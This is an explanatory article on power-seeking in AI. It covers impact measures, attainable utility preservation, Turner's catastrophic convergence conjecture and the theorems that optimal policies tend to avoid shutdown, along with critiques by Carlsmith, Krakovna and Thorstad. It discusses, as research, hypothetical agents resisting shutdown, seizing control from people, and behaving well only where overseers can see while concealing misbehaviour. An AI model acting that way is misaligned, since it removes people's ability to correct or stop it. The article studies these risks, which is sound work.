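# Power-seeking AI and penalties on gaining power

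## Goals, attainable utility and side effects

Power-seeking, in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), means acting to gain abilities, resources or control that would help with almost any goal. Researchers worry about it because designers seldom manage to specify exactly what they want. A capable system that pursues a slightly wrong goal can damage things near its task, or gain so much control that people can no longer correct it. Some proposed remedies keep the goal unchanged and add a penalty when the system's actions change too much around it or make it too capable. Most of this work uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical scores.

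### Reward, policy and attainable utility

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot or a program. At each time step it is in some state, meaning the condition of its surroundings, and it picks an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. The states, actions, probabilities, reward function and discount factor together form a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

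An agent's primary goal is the reward function that designers give it for its task. This function may differ from what people want, and problems arise from that difference. Treating the reward function as the agent's goal is an idealisation, since training a system on reward does not guarantee that it will pursue reward.

Suppose a robot runs a small factory that makes 10 paperclips a day, with a reward of 1 per paperclip and a discount factor γ of 0.9. Today's output is worth 10, tomorrow's 9, and the next day's 8.1. The series never ends, but its sum is finite, so working forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. A γ closer to 1 makes the agent more far-sighted. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a default γ of 0.996 in its experiments, which would make the same factory worth 2,500.

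The figure of 100 is the factory's attainable utility for the paperclip goal: the most reward the agent could expect if it pursued that goal optimally from now on. For a state s the symbol is V*(s), and the definition is

V*(s) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. For an action a in state s the symbol is Q*(s, a). It supposes that the agent takes action a now, whether or not that is wise, and acts optimally from the next step on:

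Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected V* of the next state

Inaction, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing for one step. If the robot idles for a day, the factory makes no paperclips today but is still worth 100 tomorrow, so Q*(s, ∅) = 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90. Running the machine as usual gives 10 + 90 = 100. Overdriving it to get 15 paperclips today wrecks it for good, so that gives 15 + 0 = 15.

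Attainable utility measures what an agent could get, not what it has already got. Suppose the robot can spend one day installing a second identical machine, and can do this only once. The factory makes no paperclips that day but is worth 200 afterwards, so the action is worth 0 + 0.9 × 200 = 180. V* assumes the robot follows the best available policy, so the factory is worth 180 as soon as the option exists, even before the robot starts the installation.

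A single state also has a separate attainable utility for each goal. Suppose a second goal gives 1 point for each day the factory floor is clean, and its attainable utility is 10. If the robot then spills paint that nobody can remove, that figure falls to 0, but the attainable utility for paperclips doesn't change. An agent that optimizes only for paperclips therefore has no reason to avoid the spill.

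### Side effects and impact measures

The paint is a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the task did not require and the reward function leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, without any malice or malfunction. Suppose the straight route takes 4 steps and the detour takes 6, with a reward of 1 on arrival. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the straight route is worth about 0.66 and the detour about 0.53, and breaking the vase changes neither value. A robot that maximizes this reward will break the vase however small the straight route's advantage is.

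A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot could also damage many other things in the room, such as by shorting out an electrical socket or damaging a wall, and that the designer may not be able to list them all. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, described how the list grows with the AI's capabilities. The designer first adds "and don't kill anyone", then further clauses against imprisoning people or reducing their happiness or liberty. The Alignment Forum's *Low impact* page makes the related point that a blacklist of forbidden effects fails when a system gains the ability to affect something nobody thought to include.

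Correcting the list afterwards may not help either. Turner and colleagues imagine a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because of an error in its reward function. Even if the designers fix the error at once, the equipment is still broken.

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an agent's action changes the world, or changes what can be achieved in it. It is meant to spare the designer from listing every side effect to avoid. The designer multiplies the score by a penalty weight, λ, and subtracts the result from the task reward. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the aim as the "do nothing else" part of an instruction. Amodei and colleagues argued that a disruption is more likely to hurt than to help, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

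The penalty must still allow the agent to do its task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase while crossing a room with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the task. A ban on all irreversible acts would rule out the omelette, however much someone wanted it. A weighted penalty can be large enough to outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, yet smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

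Every penalty on side effects needs a baseline, a state or course of events to measure change against. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, including changes other people make. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a toy sushi restaurant environment, where an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state has an incentive to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing, that incentive disappears, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

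Inaction is easy to define in a toy world, where it is one of the available actions, but harder to define in reality. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would likely cause a crash.

A deeper dispute is whether impact can be measured without knowing what people care about. Work on impact measures rests on the hope that "change little" is a simpler idea than "do nothing bad", and so easier to write down correctly. But everything an agent does changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently as a result and tips a close election. They argue that this should not count as high impact, because many other trivial events could have had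 the same result, and they try to exclude such cases by counting only changes that someone could have predicted. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that she thought a useful measure free of human values was probably impossible, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. One of her examples, from Armstrong, was a bucket of water knocked into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special to someone. She still saw a use for a separate impact term, partly because people could read and inspect it more easily than a reward function learned as a whole.

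### One very capable system

A broken vase is a small loss, but arguments about power concern a system whose mistakes nobody can undo. The usual word for the extreme case is "singleton", which Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It may be good, bad or neutral, and it may contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends.

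Bostrom thought a singleton could form if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and used that lead to stop others from catching up. He worried that there would be no second chance if a singleton went wrong. When one state among many goes wrong, rivals can overtake it, its citizens can leave, and better-run neighbours can serve as a model. None of these remedies works against a bad singleton, which might also last forever.

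Much of the theory of power-seeking assumes one very capable system in a world where nothing else is its equal. The mathematics above includes this assumption, since a Markov decision process has one agent and treats everyone else's actions as part of the probabilities of moving between states. This simplification makes the problem tractable, but not everyone accepts it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts less weight than some earlier work on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that most discussion of AI has assumed a singleton, and contrasts this with a future containing many AIs of roughly equal power. Where such rivals exist, a system that tries to seize control may meet resistance that the one-agent model leaves out.

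Unlike a system that becomes a singleton, one that only does its job, such as painting cars or filling an order, leaves the rest of the world much as it was, and people can then correct it or switch it off. But the wording of the job does not determine which kind of system the designers will get. Armstrong and Levinstein note that "filter spam" is compatible with shutting down the internet, and that a naive version of "make paperclips" requires taking over the Earth's resources, because more resources always mean more paperclips.

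Capping the goal, say at a thousand paperclips, removes the need for endless expansion but may not remove every reason for excess. The Alignment Forum page uses the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice as an example. The apprentice's brooms multiply and keep overfilling a cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. Alex Turner later generalized this pattern in his catastrophic convergence conjecture that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because those goals reward gaining power.

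### From physical change to the ability to achieve goals

The first proposals penalised change to the physical world. Armstrong sketched one on the forum LessWrong in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, and he and Levinstein developed it in a paper dated 2015 and posted in 2017. Their AI would compare the world with one in which nobody had ever turned it on, across perhaps billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A commenter on the LessWrong post had already objected that an AI with such a penalty might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale just to cancel its own butterfly effects and hold the world to its expected course. The penalty, which was meant to limit the AI's impact, would then give it a reason to take control.

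In 2016 Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising an agent's influence as well as its effects, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it never meant to spill any. They considered measuring influence by empowerment, a quantity from information theory that tracks how precisely an agent can control its future. They found this measure inadequate because it does not reflect the size of an agent's impact, so a button that cuts power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment.

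In June 2018 Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty based on the agent's options instead of physical quantities. It penalized lost reachability, which occurs when the agent can no longer reach a state of the world as easily as it could have if it had done nothing. Earlier methods measured only whether the agent could return to its starting state, so they treated breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad.

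Turner based the penalty on goals instead of states. His post "Towards a New Impact Measure", which LessWrong's *Impact Regularization* page dates to 18 September 2018, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), a penalty on changes in how well the agent could achieve a range of goals other than its own. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it could limit how much power the agent gains. The 2019 paper with Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in small gridworlds, and in 2020 Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting λ while the system runs, to bound the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

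## Why gaining power is a larger danger than breaking a vase

Alex Turner and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argue that an AI seizing control differs from one breaking a vase in more than the size of the side effect. After most accidents, people can still correct the system that caused them, but a system with enough power can prevent the correction.

### The argument in steps

1. A broken vase removes a limited amount of value. People can buy another or do without.
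2. People are still in charge afterwards. They can switch the robot off, fix its reward function and prevent the next breakage, so the total loss stays limited too.
3. An agent that takes control away from people removes this means of correction. Its mistakes then continue for as long as it runs, and everything people might have valued later depends on a goal that they got wrong.
4. A capable agent has reason to spare the vase while people can still switch it off, since a shutdown would end its rewards. For the same reason, it would benefit from making a shutdown impossible.
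5. So as agents become more capable, they should break fewer vases, and more of the remaining danger should come from gaining power.

The more people care about the distant future, the more they stand to lose from an agent they cannot correct. Suppose people's own goal brings them 10 points a day, which totals 100 at a discount factor of 0.9, and a clumsy robot takes away 1 point a day. If they fix the robot after five days, they lose about 4 points. If they can never fix it, they lose 10. With a discount factor of 0.996, which gives the future more weight, the same two losses are about 5 and 250. If an agent takes everything for its own goal, they lose the full 100 points, or 2,500 at the higher discount factor.

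In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith compares a power-seeking agent with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but unlike the agent, it does not work against the people cleaning it up. A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not resist when people try to stop it. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain harm from such a system before it threatened humanity's whole future.

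Turner claimed in an online exchange with Victoria Krakovna that a capable agent would spare the vase. If so, good behaviour around vases is little evidence of the agent's goal. Carlsmith makes a similar point about early warnings. Weak systems are likely to misbehave where people can catch them, but stronger systems can better predict which attempts people would detect. Training that penalises lying, for example, may teach a system to avoid only the lies that people would notice. Visible misbehaviour could therefore fall because a system's goals have improved or because it has become better at hiding what it does.

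The incentive to spare the vase works only on an agent that understands the threat of shutdown and gives weight to later rewards, and only for damage that people would notice, object to and trace to the agent. A robot in an empty building, for example, has no such reason to avoid breaking things.

Attempts to gain power can also fail. Carlsmith thinks people might well contain AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, and that a frightening incident could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. High-profile nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. But correction can be slow. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on it in the 1980s, and climate change was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote. The claim that all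 later value is at risk therefore applies to agents that succeed in gaining control or that people correct too slowly.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

In 2020 Turner condensed this reasoning into his conjecture that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because those goals reward gaining power.

The optimal policies here are Blackwell-optimal, meaning they remain optimal as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In the paperclip factory, installing a second machine first is worth 20γ/(1 − γ), while running one machine forever is worth 10/(1 − γ). Installing is better whenever γ is above 0.5, however far-sighted the robot becomes. Turner counts a goal as aligned if all its Blackwell-optimal policies do what people want. Any other goal is unaligned, including many that look harmless.

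Turner calls an event a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. An objective catastrophe does this to a great many agents at once. His example is a meteor hitting the Earth, which lowers the attainable utility of people, AI systems and trout. Even odd goals, such as building red cubes or looking at blue things, become harder. The loss counts even if the agents don't exist. For example, breaking an empty fish tank still destroys the ability of a fish to live there.

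Other catastrophes affect only one set of values. An agent that cares only about universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe loses everything when somebody ties one, but agents with other goals are unaffected. Turner argues that few events would ruin human values in this way. Much of what people care about adds up across places and times, so after a bad event in one place they can still make things better elsewhere. Most catastrophes for people would therefore be catastrophes for most other goals too. Turner treats even an event that traumatises all humans but leaves trout and machines untouched as a general loss of power, because the traumatised people would also be worse at unrelated goals such as building red cubes.

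A successful takeover lowers attainable utility for nearly everyone except the agent that carries it out. One reader pointed out that an agent instructed to avoid objective catastrophes would still have a reason to depose humanity, provided it left enough of the world intact for other goals. Turner answered that he was not proposing an agent that optimises for avoiding them and meant the distinction only as a way of thinking about harm.

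He derives the conjecture from two narrower claims:

- As long as people keep control over the future, their long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high.
- Realistically, an agent has reason to take control from people only in order to gain power for its own goal.

The argument for the second claim is that agents compete for resources. Turner imagines someone who takes over another person's settlement, fortifies it and hires guards. The new owner could still let the old one farm there, but being able to doesn't give them a reason to. Two agents with the same reward function can also compete. If each is rewarded for the coffee it drinks itself, each wants the other's coffee. So an agent that doesn't hate people may still push them aside for resources it could use. Turner supported this with theorems on power-seeking, but he was only 70% confident in the conjecture.

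### From "no power-seeking" to "no catastrophe"

The conjecture appeals to designers because it would let them prevent catastrophe without writing down what people value. If every catastrophe comes from power-seeking, then an agent that does not seek power causes no catastrophe. Turner built a penalty on gains in power around this idea. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the conjecture in a review, although he thought the argument for it was intuitive and far from ironclad. In his view, researchers should mainly try to prevent AI systems from causing catastrophes intentionally, and should not expect to guarantee that accidents never happen.

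But Turner's wording is that unaligned goals "tend to" have catastrophic optimal policies, and the contrapositive needs a rule without exceptions. Another reader gave the example of people teleported to the Moon, who tend to die from lack of oxygen. It does not follow that they would tend to survive if they had oxygen, since other conditions there could kill them. The reader proposed a much stronger version, that for any goal that does not value harm in itself, if the optimal policy is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason. This version supports the inference, but a single counterexample can refute it.

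Suppose that 80 out of 100 unaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies, and that 76 of those policies are catastrophic because of power-seeking. Blocking power-seeking could still leave more than 4 goals that lead to catastrophe, because an agent that can't follow its best policy will follow the best one still available, which may also be catastrophic. The conjecture covers only the policies that agents would choose freely, so it doesn't establish whether the replacements are safe.

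Turner estimated a 70% chance that the conjecture is true and, if it is, an 85% chance that a correctly implemented penalty on power would prevent catastrophe. Together, these give about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and the penalty would work.

### Catastrophes that add nothing to the agent's power

Krakovna doubted that power-seeking would be the main way for a superintelligent system to do great harm. Global disasters that people already worry about, such as pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, do not require anyone to take over the world. She gave the example of an AI doing research in a biology laboratory, where an accident kills most or all life on the planet. If the accident does not help the AI earn more reward, power-seeking cannot explain it.

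Turner allowed for such cases when he stated the conjecture. His example was an AI that triggers a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. He claimed only that when a catastrophic policy is optimal for some goal, it is usually optimal because the agent gains power. The laboratory accident brings the AI no reward, so the AI has no reason to choose a policy that leads to it.

The robot gets no reward for breaking the vase, but its optimal route still goes through the vase because the detour takes two more steps. Likewise, if safety procedures slow research down and the reward function covers only the research, the optimal policy skips them. A catastrophic policy can therefore be optimal merely because the safe one takes longer.

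The idea of an objective catastrophe provides part of an answer. A disaster that lowers almost everyone's attainable utility usually lowers the agent's too, for example by leaving fewer working laboratories. A far-sighted agent would then have its own reason to follow the procedures. This protection fails if the disaster kills people but spares whatever the agent needs, or if the agent does not foresee the accident. Krakovna's example is therefore an exception to the stricter version of the conjecture. It does not refute the "tend to" version, but nobody has shown how common such exceptions are. Turner noted alongside his 70% estimate that her examples pointed the other way.

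Krakovna raised a related problem with the small simulated worlds that researchers use to test for side effects. Suppose a person cares only about green patterns in such a world, and an agent permanently destroys all of them. She wrote that it is "cold comfort" that the agent did not seek power. Turner replied that the conjecture does not apply to these tests because it is about agents in the real world or another complex environment with many agents. His reply narrows the conjecture's scope, and the conjecture offers no protection when people lose something irreplaceable to an agent that gains nothing from the loss.

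Turner also excludes goals that value harm for its own sake. An agent with such a goal would cause a catastrophe because it wanted one. Since power would still be useful to it, limiting its power would reduce the damage, but it could do harm with whatever power it already had.

Small harms are harder to dismiss, because the vase argument works only if people notice each loss and correct the agent before the next. If a system makes millions of decisions a day and each does slightly more harm than it appears to, the total can grow very large before anyone responds. People can also give up control gradually, without anyone seizing it, because each step is convenient. AI could make the world change so quickly that people rely on it to understand their situation, and eventually to choose what to do about it.

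Turner explicitly left out the risk from many AI systems together, because his conjecture considers a single smart AI acting on the world. With many systems, limiting each one's power may not limit their combined power. If each of a thousand systems takes over a tenth of one percent of the important decisions, no single system is very powerful, but together they have taken all of those decisions from people. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which have little power over their future although no single human or institution rules the world. He adds that rival AI systems might also check each other, so having more of them is not always worse for people.

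### Whether human values are robust enough

The conjecture also requires that people do reasonably well for as long as they stay in control. In an older essay, *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, questioned how robust human values are. He imagined a mind that had almost every human value but lacked boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might replay a single highly optimised experience forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery but not the discovery itself, and fill the future with false feelings of success. Yudkowsky concluded that losing any one of several parts of human value would leave the future nearly worthless, and that people cannot give up control of the future and still end up with anything of value.

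If Yudkowsky is right, losing control is even worse than the vase argument suggests, because an agent with nearly the right values could still produce a nearly worthless future. But his examples do not directly contradict the claim that people do well while they keep control. Turner discussed the boredom example and answered that even if human values are fragile, people's ability to achieve them is not. People with energy, resources, time and competence can notice that life has become repetitive and change it.

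He later described fragility as a measure of sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome gets when someone slightly changes the goals that steer it. This depends on the system pursuing those goals. A small error in the goal may be disastrous if the system is an unstoppable maximiser, but may matter little if people can keep adjusting the system.

The kind of error in a reward function also matters. If a faulty reward function never differs from the correct one by more than ε at any step, the policy that is best under the faulty function earns at most 2ε less per step than the best policy, measured by the correct function. The bound is 2ε because the faulty function may overrate the chosen policy by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε. In a factory that should earn 10 points a day, an error of at most half a point a day loses at most 1 point a day. The LessWrong post *On the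 fragility of values* reaches a similar result for utility functions. Adding a small extra term to a complete statement of human values does little damage, so values are fairly robust once someone has written them out in full but fragile while someone is still defining them.

Leaving out boredom makes ε enormous, because the faulty function gives a very high score to an endlessly repeated experience that deserves almost none. The guarantee is then useless. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that the world can still contain plenty of something that nobody is trying to maximise. For instance, the modern economy burns fuel and so produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without aiming to. This helps only when the missing value happens to be a by-product of what the agent does pursue, and repeating one experience does not produce variety.

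Carlsmith, who has since examined the idea more closely, defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will be worth little to the other. He points out that the standard example, a machine that wants only paperclips, differs from people by much more than "slightly". An AI that aims to be helpful and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those mean is a fairer test. It is much less clear how intensely such a system would have to optimise before its actions diverged from a good system's.

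Carlsmith also notes that the reasons for expecting fragility apply between humans. When people keep control, only some particular people hold it, and people's values differ. A group that used very capable AI to optimise the future for its own ideals could leave everyone else with little that they value, even if humanity never lost control to a machine. Turner's claim that people do well while they keep control therefore needs the extra condition that either nobody optimises the future that hard or those in charge leave room for what other people value.

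Fragility also affects how much an AI might want to take over. If a takeover is very easy, fragility hardly matters, because an agent that could get 99% of what it wants in a world run by people may still take control for the last 1%. If a takeover is difficult and risky, the agent has to weigh what it could get under human control against the chance of failure. An agent whose goal clashed sharply with human values would expect little from a future run by people, so it would have more reason to take the risk. Carlsmith suggests that credible promises to share power could reduce this incentive, because the agent would then have something to lose.

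### How far an agent would go for power

An argument about optimal policies may not describe real agents, which can have several goals at once. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than either, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". It says that many agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money is useful for most things people want, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

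Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. But an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, and nobody would expect it to take over the world. To pose that danger, an AI's goal would have to be more seriously wrong, for instance by giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or by valuing something else so strongly that it outweighs that harm. He thinks the known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal are far less serious, and many involve very simple systems. For example, one program that learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests.

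Thorstad's examples from language models are less persuasive. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is evidence that the model can recognise the moral problem when someone points it out, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do during a long task, since Carlsmith expects capable systems to be good at predicting which answers people want.

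Turner has also become more doubtful about treating AI systems as maximisers. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that if an AI surveyed all the outcomes it could bring about and chose the best by some fixed rule, only a very small set of rules would lead it to a non-catastrophic one. But he added that maximising an objective may be a poor description of humans and their goals. He later attached a warning to his essay on the conjecture, saying that it had wrongly treated reward functions as specifying a system's goals. The conjecture could therefore be true of ideal maximisers and still poorly predict what trained systems do.

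## When pursuing a goal leads to gaining power

The catastrophic convergence conjecture relies on the idea that power is useful for most goals. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), had already argued for this idea informally. An agent that wants coffee and an agent that wants to prove a theorem can both use more electricity, and neither will succeed if someone switches it off. Bostrom listed five things that would help with a wide range of goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The usual name for this idea is instrumental convergence, because many goals converge on the same instruments, or means.

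Researchers dispute parts of the list. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Survival and resources are harder to dispute, but some researchers suspect that people who expect machines to want them are projecting human ambition onto software.

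### Power as average attainable utility

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose final version appeared in 2021, tried to settle this with mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The attainable utility V*(s) measures how well an agent in state s could do at one goal, so its average over many goals measures how well the agent could do whatever its goal turned out to be. In their setting a reward function R gives a number to each state, and the formula is

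Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the attainable utility for the reward function R in question. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted total into a reward per step. Without it, the average would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. For example, a state that pays 1 forever has V* = 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first 1 leaves γ/(1 − γ), and the factor turns this back into 1.

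The average also requires a probability for each goal. The simplest choice is to draw every state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An end state, which the agent can never leave, then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A junction that leads to two end states has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two draws. With three end states, the power is 3/4.

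Which state has the most power depends on the probabilities assigned to the possible goals. If the only possible goal is to be switched off, the "off" state has the most power. The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. For any given person, there is a policy under which they buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

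### One end state or three

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. It can go left into A, a permanent state such as being switched off, or right to a junction, from which it can enter B, C or D and stay there forever. The rewards of all these states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

For a robot that barely discounts future reward, the extra step at the junction makes almost no difference, so the best route depends only on which end state has the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are to the right, so going right is optimal for three quarters of goals.

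A less patient robot gives some weight to the reward at the junction. If the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, going right is optimal for 1/2 + γ/4 of goals. At γ = 0 the robot compares only the two possible next states, and the share is one half. At γ = 0.9 it is 72.5%, and it approaches 75% as γ approaches 1.

The result for a patient robot doesn't depend on independent draws. Take any goal for which A is best and swap A's reward with that of B, C or D:

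| Goal | A | B | C | D | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Left |
| A and B swapped | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Right |
| A and C swapped | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| A and D swapped | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 | Right |

Every goal that favours left produces three goals that favour right. Reversing the swap recovers the original goal, so this method never counts a goal twice. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four end states, 6 favour left and 18 favour right.

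This is the symmetry argument behind the theorem. For a patient agent, if the long-run outcomes available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the first choice as the second. Turner and colleagues proved only this much, and conjectured that the imbalance would grow with the number of copies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later proved that with n copies, at least n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements favour the first choice, which is three quarters when n is 3.

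### What the theorem proves

The main application is to shutdown. If a model represents shutdown as a permanent end state, and the agent could settle into several other states instead, then most rearrangements of any goal make it optimal for a patient agent to avoid shutdown. The proof does not assume that the agent has human-like ambition. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost can kill the player immediately, which leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of later outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

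The results hold for optimal policies in Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues note that in many real tasks the agent can see only part of the state, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also prove less about power than their title suggests. In one of their counterexamples, one action leads to a state with three possible long-run outcomes, and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first state has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but moving there is optimal for only a third of goals because it is a detour for the rest.

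The proof does not cover other agents. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

"Most goals" also has a special meaning here, since the theorem counts rearrangements of a reward function and gives each the same weight. Turner and colleagues observe that an optimal policy would tend not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. But the box-moving robot described by Amodei and colleagues breaks a vase because its reward function is one of the exceptions. Designers choose a particular reward function, which may be an exception in either direction.

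### Beyond optimal agents

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the argument works for any decision rule that someone can redirect by changing a setting, such as the utility function, even if the agent is not optimal. They call a rule retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, for every setting that makes it favour the first set, some rearrangement of that setting makes it favour the second.

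Their simplest example is a Pac-Man player who can be killed by a ghost, eat an apple or eat a cherry. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer chooses a fruit in four of the six possible orders, and so does an agent that tries to get the worst outcome. A satisficer, which picks at random among all outcomes above some threshold, shows a weaker tendency. With a threshold of 3, it always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one fruit both pass, so it is equally likely to die or survive.

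The same tendency appears in agents that are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options, in quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of their options, and more generally in any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available choices. Making an agent optimize less hard is therefore not enough to remove the tendency. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always goes left whatever its settings, because that rule is not retargetable, but such a rule has little practical use.

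Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. If a designer rewards an agent only for being in the starting state of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is hard to explore, the agent will learn to stay there. If the designer moves the reward to the end of the game, a weak algorithm never finds it and its behaviour doesn't change, while a strong algorithm learns to leave and finish the game. The same reasoning would also explain why weak agents do not resist shutdown, since they could not learn how under any reward function.

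The prediction still depends on whether the setting redirects the rule among moves or among later outcomes. Suppose that four of the five opening moves in a game are fatal. If the setting can redirect the rule only among opening moves, the rule will tend to choose a fatal one, because there are more of them. If it can redirect the rule among later outcomes, the rule will tend to choose the safe move, because most later outcomes require being alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider redirection among moves less worrying and less useful in practice than redirection among outcomes.

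### What a count of goals leaves out

Thorstad's "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. This is much stronger than anything in these theorems. Thorstad objects that the theorems show at most that agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Turner's definition of power also doesn't specify what the power is for, so an agent seeking power may be putting itself in the best position to save whales or help people.

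The best reply is that avoiding shutdown is serious in itself, because it removes people's main way of correcting the agent. But the theorem does not show how far an agent would go to stay on, or whether it could succeed.

One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can do nothing but, say, count sheep in various ways. It can move freely within the network but can never leave. If Dreamland had nine such states and the rest of the world offered three permanent outcomes, the counting argument would imply that Dreamland is optimal for three quarters of a patient agent's goals. Either this is an easy solution to the problem of shutdown, or the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

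Defenders of the theorem can reply that real goals concern things like filled orders or cured patients, and that Dreamland's states don't differ in these. An agent with such a goal would value the nine states almost equally, so having all nine available would be little better than having one. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge about the agent's goals that the theorem was meant not to require.

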